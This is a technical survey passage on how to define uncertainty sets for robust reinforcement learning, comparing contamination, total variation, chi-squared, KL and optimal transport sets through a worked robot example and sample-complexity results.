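# Defining uncertainty sets for robust reinforcement learning without knowledge of the likely disturbances

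## What an uncertainty set is and what has to be chosen

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The program usually learns in one environment, often a simulator, and then works in another. The two seldom match exactly, and a program that scores well in the first can fail badly in the second. One response is robust reinforcement learning, in which the designer chooses a collection of environments, called the uncertainty set or sometimes the ambiguity set, and trains the program for the best result in the worst of them. This protects against environments inside the set but gives no guarantee about those outside it, so the choice of set matters a great deal. The choice is hardest when nobody knows beforehand what will go wrong.

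### The ordinary problem and the robust one

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and a transition kernel, which is the rule giving the probability of each next state after a given state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead carries the weight $\gamma^t$. The value function gives the expected discounted total from each starting state $s$, under a policy $\pi$ and a kernel $P$:

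$$v^{\pi,P}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ stands for the reward $t$ steps after the start, and $r(s,a,s')$ below for the reward of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. Values make long problems tractable because they reduce planning to one step at a time. The best value of a state satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$v(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

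which equates the value of a state with the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side over and over. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, proves that with finitely many states and actions some optimal policy depends only on the current state and never randomises.

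A small example makes the later comparisons concrete. A robot has two actions, and there are three spots where it might land.

| Landing spot | Position | Value | Probability after "forward" | Probability after the second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| C (collapsed floor) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring immediate reward and discount, "forward" is worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 8 = 9.8$ and the second action is worth 8, so the robot should go forward. This calculation doesn't use the positions. The example includes them because some measures of how far one environment departs from another use the distance between outcomes.

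Now suppose that the kernel in deployment may differ from the one in the table. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the uncertainty set, the collection of kernels to guard against. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; v^{\pi,P}(s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state in which the agent starts, and the inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return. Researchers often picture the problem as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the kernel that minimises that policy's return. The adversary may be a second learning program or a minimisation step inside the algorithm.

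Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace the idea to the 1970s, when most authors bounded the unknown probabilities with linear inequalities. These bounds were convenient, but they described statistical error poorly and produced very cautious policies. Ou and Bi credit the modern form to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The two papers independently built sets from statistical divergences, norms and likelihood regions, and extended value iteration to those sets.

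If the deployment kernel lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the policy's expected return is at least its worst-case return over $\mathcal{P}$. If the designer builds $\mathcal{P}$ from random observations of a fixed true kernel, this bound holds with at least the probability that $\mathcal{P}$ contains the true kernel, a result whose proof Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. Both guarantees hold for any set, however unreasonable, so they don't help the designer choose one.

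### Rectangularity

The robust problem has its own Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains every distribution over next states that some kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. For each action, the algorithm finds the worst such distribution, then takes the action whose worst case is best. For the robot, it solves two small minimisations over distributions on A, B and C, one for each action, and compares the results.

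The equation gives the right answer only if the separate worst cases fit together into a single kernel that belongs to the set. For example, if one friction coefficient governs every floor in a building, low friction may be worst in the corridor and high friction worst on the ramp. No environment in the set has both, but the equation evaluates the policy as if it faced both. Grand-Clément gives a simpler example, in which a single probability $p$ controls the transitions out of two states and the worst case is $p=1$ at one and $p=0$ at the other.

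Rectangularity removes the conflict. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of the sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, so the adversary may choose the next-state distribution for each state and action independently of all the others. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states and allows the distributions for different actions in the same state to be linked. Ou and Bi explain that the adversary chooses after seeing the agent's action under (s,a)-rectangularity, but must choose before seeing it under s-rectangularity. The s-rectangular adversary is weaker and generally leads to less cautious policies, but the best policy may have to randomise, in which case the maximum in the equation is over probability distributions on actions.

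With an (s,a)-rectangular set, robust value iteration converges at the same rate $\gamma$ as ordinary value iteration, though the minimisation in each round adds an amount of work that depends on the set. Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. The proof in Grand-Clément's notes, adapted from Goh and colleagues, uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph contains a tour that visits every node once and returns to the start. The states are the graph's nodes and the only reward is at the starting node, so the adversary tries to keep the process away from that node for as long as possible. The return falls to a certain minimum exactly when such a tour exists.

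Grand-Clément shows that, for a closed set of kernels, the robust Bellman equation above gives the correct optimum for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set's convex hull (the set together with all mixtures of its members) is (s,a)-rectangular. A designer who wants step-by-step solutions for arbitrary tasks therefore has to accept the product structure, even where it admits combinations that no physical system would produce.

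### Two meanings of "model-free"

Papers on robust reinforcement learning often describe a method as model-free, which can mean two things. The first meaning comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) uses "model" for the transition kernel and the rewards together. A model-based method estimates the model from samples and then plans using that estimate. A model-free method, such as Q-learning, learns the values of actions directly from observed transitions. The second meaning is that the designer can define the uncertainty set without a physical model of the disturbances or a list of factors such as friction, mass or pushes.

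Whether an algorithm is model-free is a separate question from whether its design uses knowledge of the likely disturbances. The robust algorithm that Chi and colleagues present is model-based. It draws $N$ samples for every state and action, estimates the kernel from the observed frequencies, and runs robust value iteration on a set around the estimate. That set contains every kernel within a given statistical distance of the estimate, and its definition doesn't mention any physical cause. Conversely, a learner could train without estimating a kernel, in a simulator where a second program pushes a walking robot's foot. This learner would be model-free in the ordinary sense, even though someone used knowledge of walking to choose where to push.

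Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, blur the line further by calling an approach model-based when it assumes that the uncertainty set is known beforehand. In their own setting the learner sees a single stream of transitions from an unknown kernel, and the set surrounds that kernel. If $p$ is the unknown distribution after some state and action, the set contains every mixture

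$$(1-R)\,p + R\,q$$

where $q$ is any distribution at all over the states. With probability $R$, in other words, the next state could be anything. The algorithm never has to store $p$. When it observes a transition, it blends the value of the state it has just reached, with weight $1-R$, and the worst value of any state, with weight $R$. Its memory is one number per state and action, where a stored kernel would need one for every combination of state, action and next state. So the method learns without estimating a kernel, and its set contains no physics either. The number $R$ still has to come from somewhere, and Wang and Zou treat it as a design parameter that the algorithm receives in advance.

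The term "model-free" is clearer if it refers only to learning from sampled transitions without estimating the kernel or using a simulator's parameters. The second distinction needs separate terms. A general perturbation family is a way of varying the environment that a designer can state without knowing the task, such as "all kernels within this distance". A task-specific disturbance model specifies which physical or task factors may vary and how.

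### The four choices

Chi and colleagues define the set for each state and action by a formula that shows what a designer has to supply:

$$\mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(P^0_{s,a}) = \{\,P_{s,a} : \rho(P_{s,a},\,P^0_{s,a}) \le \sigma\,\}$$

Defining this set requires four choices: the centre $P^0$, the quantity that varies (here the distribution over next states), the distance $\rho$, which fixes the shape, and the radius $\sigma$, which fixes the size. Other constructions can be described by the same four choices, including some that never explicitly define a set.

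**The centre** is usually the nominal environment, the one in which the agent trains or from which it takes its samples. Using it requires no theory of what might go wrong, although someone still had to build the simulator or decide where to collect the data. Some sets have no such centre. Wang and Zou object to an earlier model-free method, by Roy and colleagues (2017), that relaxed the set until it no longer depended on the sampled kernel. The relaxed set is pessimistic, and they see little justification for being robust to it because it is no longer centred on an environment that probably resembles the target.

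A designer has to choose **what varies**. It can be the transition probabilities, the agent's actions before they take effect, its observations, the rewards, or a physical parameter such as friction. These options overlap but are not equivalent. In the robot example, changing the landing probabilities of "forward" directly gives a different range of outcomes from occasionally replacing "forward" with the second action.

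**The shape** determines which departures count as equally large. Chi and colleagues work through the example of total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. This equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one set into the other. They also mention the chi-squared, $L_p$ and Kullback–Leibler measures, which each rank departures differently. Ou and Bi sort the wider literature into three kinds of set: parametric sets restrict the unknown transition probabilities, moment-based sets restrict quantities such as a mean or a variance, and discrepancy-based sets restrict the distance from a reference distribution.

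In the robot example, this can change the robust policy even though the robot and the nominal environment stay the same. Suppose that the second action stays perfectly reliable and that the set contains only kernels that move probability from A to B after "forward". The worst-case value of "forward" then never falls below 8, however large the set is, so "forward" is never the worse choice. If the probability moves from A to C instead, every 0.01 moved lowers the value of "forward" by 0.1. Once the set permits a shift of more than 0.18, the worst-case value of "forward" is below 8 and the robust policy switches to the second action.

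**The size** is the radius, which limits how far members of the set may depart from the centre. A radius of 0 gives the ordinary, non-robust problem, while a radius of 1 in total variation gives a set that contains every kernel. Between these extremes, the designer trades off coverage against conservatism. Coverage is the extent to which the set contains the environments or failures met in deployment, and conservatism is the return given up in ordinary conditions to guard against the rest of the set.

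Data can settle the radius in one situation, when the only worry is that a finite sample gives a poor estimate of a fixed kernel. The designer can then use confidence intervals, and Grand-Clément suggests adjusting the radius for each transition to the number of times it appears in the data. That radius measures sampling error in the environment that produced the data. It doesn't account for later changes, such as a floor that collapses after data collection ends. A million earlier walks across the floor would shrink the confidence interval without making the collapse any less likely.

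"Without domain knowledge" is too coarse a description of a method. The centre of an uncertainty set can come from a simulator and its shape from a statistics textbook, while its radius comes from an engineer's sense of how bad things might get. One has to ask separately who made each choice and what they needed to know.

Some general methods define the uncertainty set by statistical distance from the training environment, by the changes that most affect the value function, or by perturbations of the agent's own actions. Others define it implicitly, through a regularisation term (a penalty added to the learning objective). Task-specific methods instead use disturbance models written by people who know the task. Domain randomisation, which trains the agent across environments with randomly drawn parameters, is closely related to these. Other methods learn the set from data.

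## The case for sets defined by statistical distance from the training environment

A designer who cannot name the likely disturbances can still limit how much deployment will differ from training. If there is no reason to expect one kind of change over another, the uncertainty set should contain every transition kernel within a certain statistical distance of the nominal one, whatever its physical cause. The learner then needs only a radius and samples from the nominal environment, so the designer doesn't have to build a simulator with adjustable friction or guess where someone might push a robot.

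### Learning from nominal samples alone

*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017) makes this case for settings where an agent can practise only in a simulator or its environment drifts over time. Such an agent can't use robust value iteration directly, because finding the worst case requires the transition probabilities and the agent sees only sampled next states.

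Their solution builds on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state. After each transition the algorithm moves the estimate a small step towards the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the largest $Q$ value in the new state. Roy and colleagues point out that a designer can often describe the uncertainty around a distribution without knowing the distribution. Let $U$ be a region of adjustments, such as a ball of fixed radius, and let the set for each state and action contain $p + x$ for every $x$ in $U$, where $p$ is the unknown nominal distribution. The paper minimises costs, but in terms of rewards the worst expected value splits into two parts:

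$$\min_{x \in U} \sum_{s'} \big(p(s') + x(s')\big) V(s') \;=\; \sum_{s'} p(s') V(s') \;+\; \min_{x \in U} \sum_{s'} x(s') V(s')$$

The observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the first part, and the second part doesn't involve $p$. Robust Q-learning is therefore ordinary Q-learning with a penalty in the target.

$p + x$ has to be a probability distribution, so it can't have negative entries. Because $p$ is unknown, the algorithm can't check which adjustments would break this rule. Roy and colleagues drop the rule and use a larger "proxy" region, where $\beta$ is the furthest that the proxy extends beyond the true region. Their convergence proof needs $\gamma(1+\beta) < 1$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ requires $\beta$ below about 0.0101. The guarantee is loose even at $\beta = 0.005$, where the error bound is 98% of the largest optimal $Q$ value.

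Because the relaxed algorithm drops the rule against negative probabilities, the penalty no longer depends on the state and action if the designer uses the same region $U$ for all of them. It then lowers every value equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so in a task that never ends the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. A region that varied between states could still change the policy, but the designer would have to decide how it should vary. The experimental support is also modest. One reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, noted that the main text contains a single robust Q-learning experiment, with more in the supplement (NIPS, 2017).

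### The contamination set and robust Q-learning

Wang and Zou's set of mixtures $(1-R)p + Rq$, usually called the contamination set, avoids the relaxation, because a mixture of two distributions is always a valid distribution. The worst $q$ puts all its probability on the state with the lowest value, which gives

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\Big[(1-R)\sum_{s'} p(s')V(s') + R \min_{x} V(x)\Big]$$

Only the sum involves the unknown $p$, and $p$ enters it linearly, so Wang and Zou's blend of the observed value and the worst value is an unbiased target:

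$$r + \gamma\big[(1-R)V(s') + R\min_x V(x)\big]$$

Wang and Zou prove that the estimates converge to the optimal robust values with probability 1 under the usual conditions on step sizes, for any discount factor below 1. They also bound the time this takes. If the agent's exploration keeps returning to every state and action, the number of steps needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ grows at most as

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

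up to logarithmic factors. Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run frequency of the least-visited state and action, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how quickly the agent's path forgets its starting point. The bound matches a known one for ordinary Q-learning to within a constant factor. The data requirement is about as light as it could be, since one continuous run through the nominal environment is enough.

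For large problems, Wang and Zou extend the method to values that are linear in features. In this setting, they evaluate a fixed policy and smooth the minimum so that it has a gradient. The smoothed version still sums over every state, which becomes impractical when there are very many states.

Wang and Zou's main experiments use two small standard tasks. In FrozenLake the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and in CartPole it balances a pole on a cart. They train the agent in a disturbed version of each task, where the next state is uniformly random with some fixed probability, and then test it in the undisturbed version. Over 30 runs, robust Q-learning earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning, and its lead grew as the disturbance and $R$ increased.

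The worst-case guarantee can't explain this result, because the undisturbed test environment is outside the contamination set for any $R$ below 1. Every member of the set keeps at least a fraction $1-R$ of each transition probability in the training environment. The training environment gives every jump across the grid some probability, but the test environment gives most of them none.

Wang and Zou use a third task, Taxi, to compare their method with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, an approach by Pinto and colleagues that trains a second program to disturb the agent. The test environment moves the agent to the lowest-valued state with a fixed probability. Robust Q-learning again earned more reward and varied less during training. The test disturbance has exactly the form assumed in the contamination set, so the comparison provides little evidence about other kinds of change.

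### Contamination as a shorter horizon

The robust equation has a simple consequence for the policy. When the reward depends only on the state and action, as Wang and Zou assume, the term $\gamma R \min_x V(x)$ is the same for every state and action. Write $m$ for the minimum, and let $W$ be the optimal value function of the nominal problem with the smaller discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$:

$$W(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'}p(s')W(s')\Big]$$

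Substituting $V = W + c$ into the robust equation shows that it holds when

$$c = \frac{\gamma R m}{1-\gamma(1-R)}$$

The robust values are the nominal values for a shorter horizon, plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect which action is best, so the robust policy is the optimal policy of the nominal environment with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$.

The change can greatly shorten how far ahead the agent effectively looks, which is commonly measured as $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this horizon is 100 steps, but setting $R = 0.1$ lowers the discount factor to 0.891 and the horizon to about 9 steps. An agent trained this way gives less weight to everything that happens later, without taking more care around any particular hazard. If the danger or the payoff lies 50 steps ahead, this could make the agent less careful.

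The equivalence can fail when episodes end, because the value of the final state is fixed, usually at 0, and the constant $c$ isn't added there. The robust problem then becomes the nominal problem with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$ and an extra reward of $\gamma R m$ at every step before the end. If the robot receives a negative reward for each step until it reaches a door, $m$ is negative and the extra term increases the penalty for each step. The robust policy may then take a quicker route to the end of the episode that the nominal policy would not take. If rewards are never negative and terminal states are worth 0, $m$ is 0 and the equivalence is exact.

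FrozenLake and CartPole, as usually scored, are both of this last kind. Robust Q-learning on them amounts to ordinary Q-learning with a smaller discount factor, which often makes it easier to learn from noisy data. The natural baseline for Wang and Zou's experiments would be an ordinary learner with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. If it did as well as the robust learner, the robust learner's advantage would have nothing to do with considering a worst case.

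### Total variation, chi-squared and KL sets

Other distances lead to sets whose effect on the policy doesn't reduce to a change of discount. Besides total variation, which is the amount of probability that has to move, the most common measures of how far an alternative $q$ lies from a nominal distribution $p$ are

$$\chi^2(q\|p) = \sum_s \frac{(q(s)-p(s))^2}{p(s)}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

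In each set, $\sigma$ is again the radius.

The total variation adversary takes up to $\sigma$ of probability from the best outcomes and gives it to the worst state anywhere. A contamination set with $R = \sigma$ lies inside this set, because mixing in a fraction $R$ of another distribution moves at most $R$ of the probability. The total variation set is therefore at least as conservative, since the minimum over a larger set can only be lower or equal. Wang and Zou wrongly conclude from the same inclusion that the total variation set is the less conservative of the two.

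The chi-squared measure divides each squared change in probability by the nominal probability, so a given change counts for more when it affects a rare outcome. For a small radius $\sigma$, the worst expected value is the nominal mean minus $\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_p(V)}$, a penalty on how much the value of the next state varies. For small changes, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) measure is about half the chi-squared measure, so it behaves similarly.

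The robot example shows how much the choice matters. Spots A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 0, and C is the collapsed floor, which neither action reaches in the nominal environment. With every set at size 0.1, the worst cases are:

| Set | Worst probability of A | of B | of C | Value of "forward" | Value of second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 9.8 | 8 |
| Contamination | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 8.82 | 7.2 |
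| Total variation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Chi-squared | 0.805 | 0.195 | 0 | 9.61 | 8 |
| KL | 0.743 | 0.257 | 0 | 9.49 | 8 |

Of the four sets, only the contamination and total variation sets include a collapsed floor. According to *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), total variation sets and sets based on transport distance (which also counts how far probability moves) can give probability to outcomes that the nominal environment never produces, while KL and chi-squared sets can't. Both divergences are infinite for such a change. The KL value of "forward" therefore never falls below 8, the value of the worst spot the nominal robot sometimes reaches. The radius means something different for each measure, so the equal sizes in the table don't represent equal amounts of caution, as Huang and colleagues also warn.

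None of the four sets changes the robot's decision, and no other radius would make the second action strictly better. In the earlier version of this example, the robot switched only because the designer had assumed that the second action was perfectly reliable. A general set allows a collapse after both actions or after neither. If the nominal samples don't contain the information that one route is safer than the other, it has to come from a source other than the statistical distance.

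### Calculating the worst case for a KL set

A KL set contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst one comes down to a search over a single number. Take any $\lambda > 0$ and reweight the nominal distribution towards low-valued states:

$$p_\lambda(s) = \frac{p(s)\,e^{-V(s)/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is never negative. Applying this to $q$ and $p_\lambda$ and expanding the logarithm gives

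$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}(q\|p_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[V]}{\lambda} + \log Z_\lambda$$

Every $q$ in the set has $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) \le \sigma$, so rearranging gives a lower bound on its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V] \ge -\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\sigma$$

The bound holds for every $\lambda$, and it becomes an equality when $q$ is $p_\lambda$ itself and lies exactly on the edge of the set. The worst case is therefore the highest of these lower bounds:

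$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\sigma}\mathbb{E}_q[V] = \max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\sigma\Big\}$$

This is the dual form of the problem. For the robot at $\sigma = 0.1$, the best $\lambda$ is about 1.76, which raises the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.257 and gives the value of 9.49 in the table. As the radius $\sigma$ grows, $\lambda$ shrinks and more probability moves to B. At $\sigma = \log 10$, about 2.3, all the probability is on B, and increasing the radius further has no effect.

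The dual depends on the nominal environment only through an expectation, so an agent can estimate it from samples, but the estimate is biased because the expectation is inside a logarithm. If the agent replaces the expectation with one observed next state, the expression becomes $V(s') - \lambda\sigma$, which is largest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $V(s')$. Over many transitions, the robot would therefore learn the nominal value 9.8 instead of the robust value 9.49. Using several samples reduces the error, but the estimate is still too high on average because $-\log$ is convex, and picking the best $\lambda$ for each batch raises it further. A chi-squared set has the same problem, since a single sample has no variance. For total variation, one-sample estimates average to the contamination value, 8.82 instead of 8.8.

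*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) removes this bias with multi-level Monte Carlo. For a given state and action, the algorithm draws a random whole number $N$ and samples $2^{N+1}$ next states. It estimates the worst case from all the samples and from each half separately, then subtracts the average of the two half-sample estimates from the full estimate. This difference estimates how much the bias changes when the sample doubles. The algorithm divides it by the probability of drawing $N$ and adds the result to a one-sample estimate. The final estimate is correct on average because the expected corrections add up to the gap between using one sample and using infinitely many.

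Wang and colleagues tested the resulting algorithms on the long-run average reward per step. In one task, a can-collecting robot trains with a 50% chance that a search succeeds, and a failed search drains the battery. When the battery was low, the policy from ordinary Q-learning searched and the robust policies waited. The ordinary policy earned more when the true chance of success stayed close to 50%, while the robust policies earned more when it could move far from 50%. A stock-ordering task with shifted customer demand showed the same pattern.

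The correction needs a lot of data, however. Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard version needs an infinite number of samples on average, because very large values of $N$ come up too often. They cap $N$, which makes the average number of samples finite but leaves a bias that shrinks exponentially as the cap rises. Either way, the agent has to try the same action from the same state many times, which is possible in a simulator that can return to a saved state but generally not with a physical robot walking across a floor.

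### Imitating the worst kernel

The reweighted distribution $p_\lambda$ suggests a different approach. Instead of computing a worst-case value, the training program can let the agent experience the worst case. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, call their version EWoK, for "estimated worst kernel". They write the worst kernel in a KL set as

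$$P_{\text{worst}}(s'|s,a) = p(s'|s,a)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{v(s')-\omega}{\kappa}\Big)$$

where $v$ is the robust value function. States worth less than the threshold $\omega$ become more likely and states worth more become less likely. The temperature $\kappa$, which plays the role of $\lambda$ above, controls how strong the effect is.

At each step EWoK samples several possible next states from the simulator and picks the agent's next state from them with probability proportional to this exponential weight. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the transitions. In the robot example, with $\kappa = 1.76$ and many samples per step, the agent would land on B about a quarter of the time instead of a tenth. In practice the method uses its current value estimates, a threshold equal to the sample average, and one $\kappa$ for all states, so the implied radius varies by state. For a fixed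 policy and exact calculations, Wang and colleagues prove that each update of the estimated kernel multiplies the error in the robust values by at most $\gamma$.

The EWoK experiments are the strongest evidence for statistical-distance sets on larger problems. They used CartPole and three simulated walking tasks, with two standard deep-learning algorithms for each group. Agents were trained in the nominal environment, then tested with changes to either the random noise or a physical property, such as the mass and length of the pole or the damping of the walker's joints. On CartPole, EWoK did better than the ordinary algorithms when conditions differed from training. It also did better than domain randomisation, even though each domain-randomised agent had trained on variations of the property being tested. On the walking tasks, EWoK generally lost less reward than the ordinary algorithms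 as conditions changed, but in the running task it earned less under nominal conditions. In further tests, a very low $\kappa$ sometimes made policies too cautious.

These results matter because the test changes weren't KL perturbations and the agent had never seen them. But the noise added during training affects how to interpret them. A KL set around a deterministic transition contains only that transition, and reweighting identical sampled next states does nothing. CartPole's standard dynamics are deterministic. The experiments therefore added random noise to the state in CartPole and to the actions in the walking tasks. This noise determined which outcomes EWoK could make more likely. Generic noise requires much less task knowledge than a list of physical parameters, but it still serves partly as a disturbance model, and the benefit might have been smaller with noise that pushed the system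 in less relevant directions.

### How much data the guarantees need

Recent theory concerns how many nominal samples a learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Most of the sharpest results assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any requested state and action. With such a simulator, ordinary reinforcement learning with $S$ states and $A$ actions needs about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

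For KL sets with a radius below 1, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, prove that the ordinary number is sufficient when multiplied by

$$1 + \min\Big\{e^{\sigma/p_{\min}},\ \frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{p_{\min}},\ \frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big\} + \frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal environment. Rare transitions matter because the adversary can make a rare bad outcome common, and a learner that has hardly ever seen the outcome can't tell how bad that would be. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the factor is about 35 if the rarest transition has probability 0.1, and about 350 if it has probability 0.001.

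Wang and colleagues also show that robust learning needs no more data than standard learning, up to constants and logarithms, when the radius is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first limit is 0.0001. In the robot example, a set of that size lets the probability of B rise from 0.1 to only about 0.104, so it gives hardly any protection. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the adversary can always force the worst next state that has any nominal probability. The learner then has to learn only which transitions can occur, and about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples are enough for any accuracy $\epsilon$.

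Other sets have different costs. For total variation, an earlier result that the same paper reports gives the optimal number as

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\min\Big\{\frac1\sigma,\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big\}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is about a tenth of the samples that ordinary learning needs. Robustness can therefore make learning easier, perhaps because a strong adversary makes the distant future matter less, as it does with contamination. For chi-squared sets at the same settings, the known bounds imply roughly 11 to 33 times as many samples as ordinary learning. Having little data is therefore a reason to prefer total variation, regardless of which disturbances are likely.

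Results for the long-run average reward need further assumptions. Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove that Q-learning and an actor-critic method, using only a nominal simulator, need a number of samples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ for contamination, total variation and transport sets. The actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of its value (the critic), and its bound grows in proportion to $SA$ for contamination and $(SA)^2$ for the other two sets. The proofs assume that the agent keeps moving through the whole state space under every kernel in the set, which limits the radius. This excludes kernels that could trap the robot in a hole, a failure that a designer might worry about.

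Huang and colleagues extend the theory to continuous states and actions, again with an actor-critic method. The method fits a generative model of the transitions to a fixed set of recorded data and uses the model to calculate worst cases. In each round of training, it also collects new transitions from the nominal environment under the current policy. The error bounds assume that the reward function is known, that the data cover the relevant states and actions, and that the recorded transitions are independent of each other. The bounds separate the error in the fitted model from the protection that the radius provides. More data reduces the model error but does not change the radius, which the designer sets.

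## The case for perturbing what the value function is most sensitive to

Someone who designs disturbances for a walking robot has to know what might happen and which of those events would make the robot fall. The value function already provides an estimate of which events would make it fall. If landing slightly to the left would sharply lower the expected return, training can prepare the robot for landings to the left, even if nobody has identified a cause for them. The designer then only has to decide what counts as a small change in the robot's state.

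The worst member of a distance-based set already depends on the value function, but some of these sets ignore how far an outcome moves. A contamination set allows a jump to any state equally, while a KL set excludes every outcome that the nominal environment never produces. Transport sets allow new outcomes but let less probability move to distant ones.

### Transport cost

Let $d(x,y)$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from outcome $x$ to outcome $y$. A transport plan $\nu$ lists how much probability moves from each nominal outcome to each new one. The optimal transport cost between the nominal distribution $\hat p$ and an alternative $q$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

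$$\mathrm{OTC}_d(\hat p, q) = \inf_{\nu}\sum_{x,y}\nu(x,y)\,d(x,y)$$

The uncertainty set contains every $q$ whose optimal transport cost is at most a radius $\epsilon$. If $d$ is an ordinary distance, this cost is the Wasserstein distance. If every move has cost 1, it is the total variation distance. Unlike a KL set, a transport set still contains other distributions when the nominal environment is deterministic.

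In the robot example, spots A, B and C have positions 0, 1 and 10 and values 10, 8 and 0. Moving probability between spots uses budget equal to the amount moved times the distance, and the total budget is 0.1. Moving probability from A to B lowers the value of "forward" by 2 for each unit of budget. Moving it from A to C lowers the value by only 1 per unit, because C is ten times as far away. The worst case is therefore to move 0.1 of probability from A to B, which lowers the value of "forward" from 9.8 to 9.6.

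The set includes some kernels in which the floor collapses, but the budget can move at most 0.01 of probability from A to C. Moving 0.1 would require a budget of 1. The worst case for "forward" doesn't involve C until the budget passes 0.9, which is enough to move all of A's probability to B. A small transport set therefore protects mainly against frequent small deviations and only weakly against rare distant failures.

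This depends on the distances between states, which someone has to specify. If C were 1 unit from A, the same budget would allow 0.1 of probability to move to C, and the value of "forward" would fall to 8.8, as under total variation. A floor can collapse directly under the robot, so distance along the floor may be a poor measure of how easily that failure could happen.

### From distributions to individual next states

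Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, turn the search over distributions into a search over next states. Take any price $\lambda \ge 0$ for transport. Every $q$ in the set has a plan that costs at most $\epsilon$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[V(y)+\lambda d(x,y)\big]-\lambda\epsilon \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat p}\Big[\min_y\{V(y)+\lambda d(x,y)\}\Big]-\lambda\epsilon$$

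By a known duality theorem, this bound is exact at the best $\lambda$. For the robot, the best $\lambda$ is 2, which gives $9.8 - 0.2 = 9.6$.

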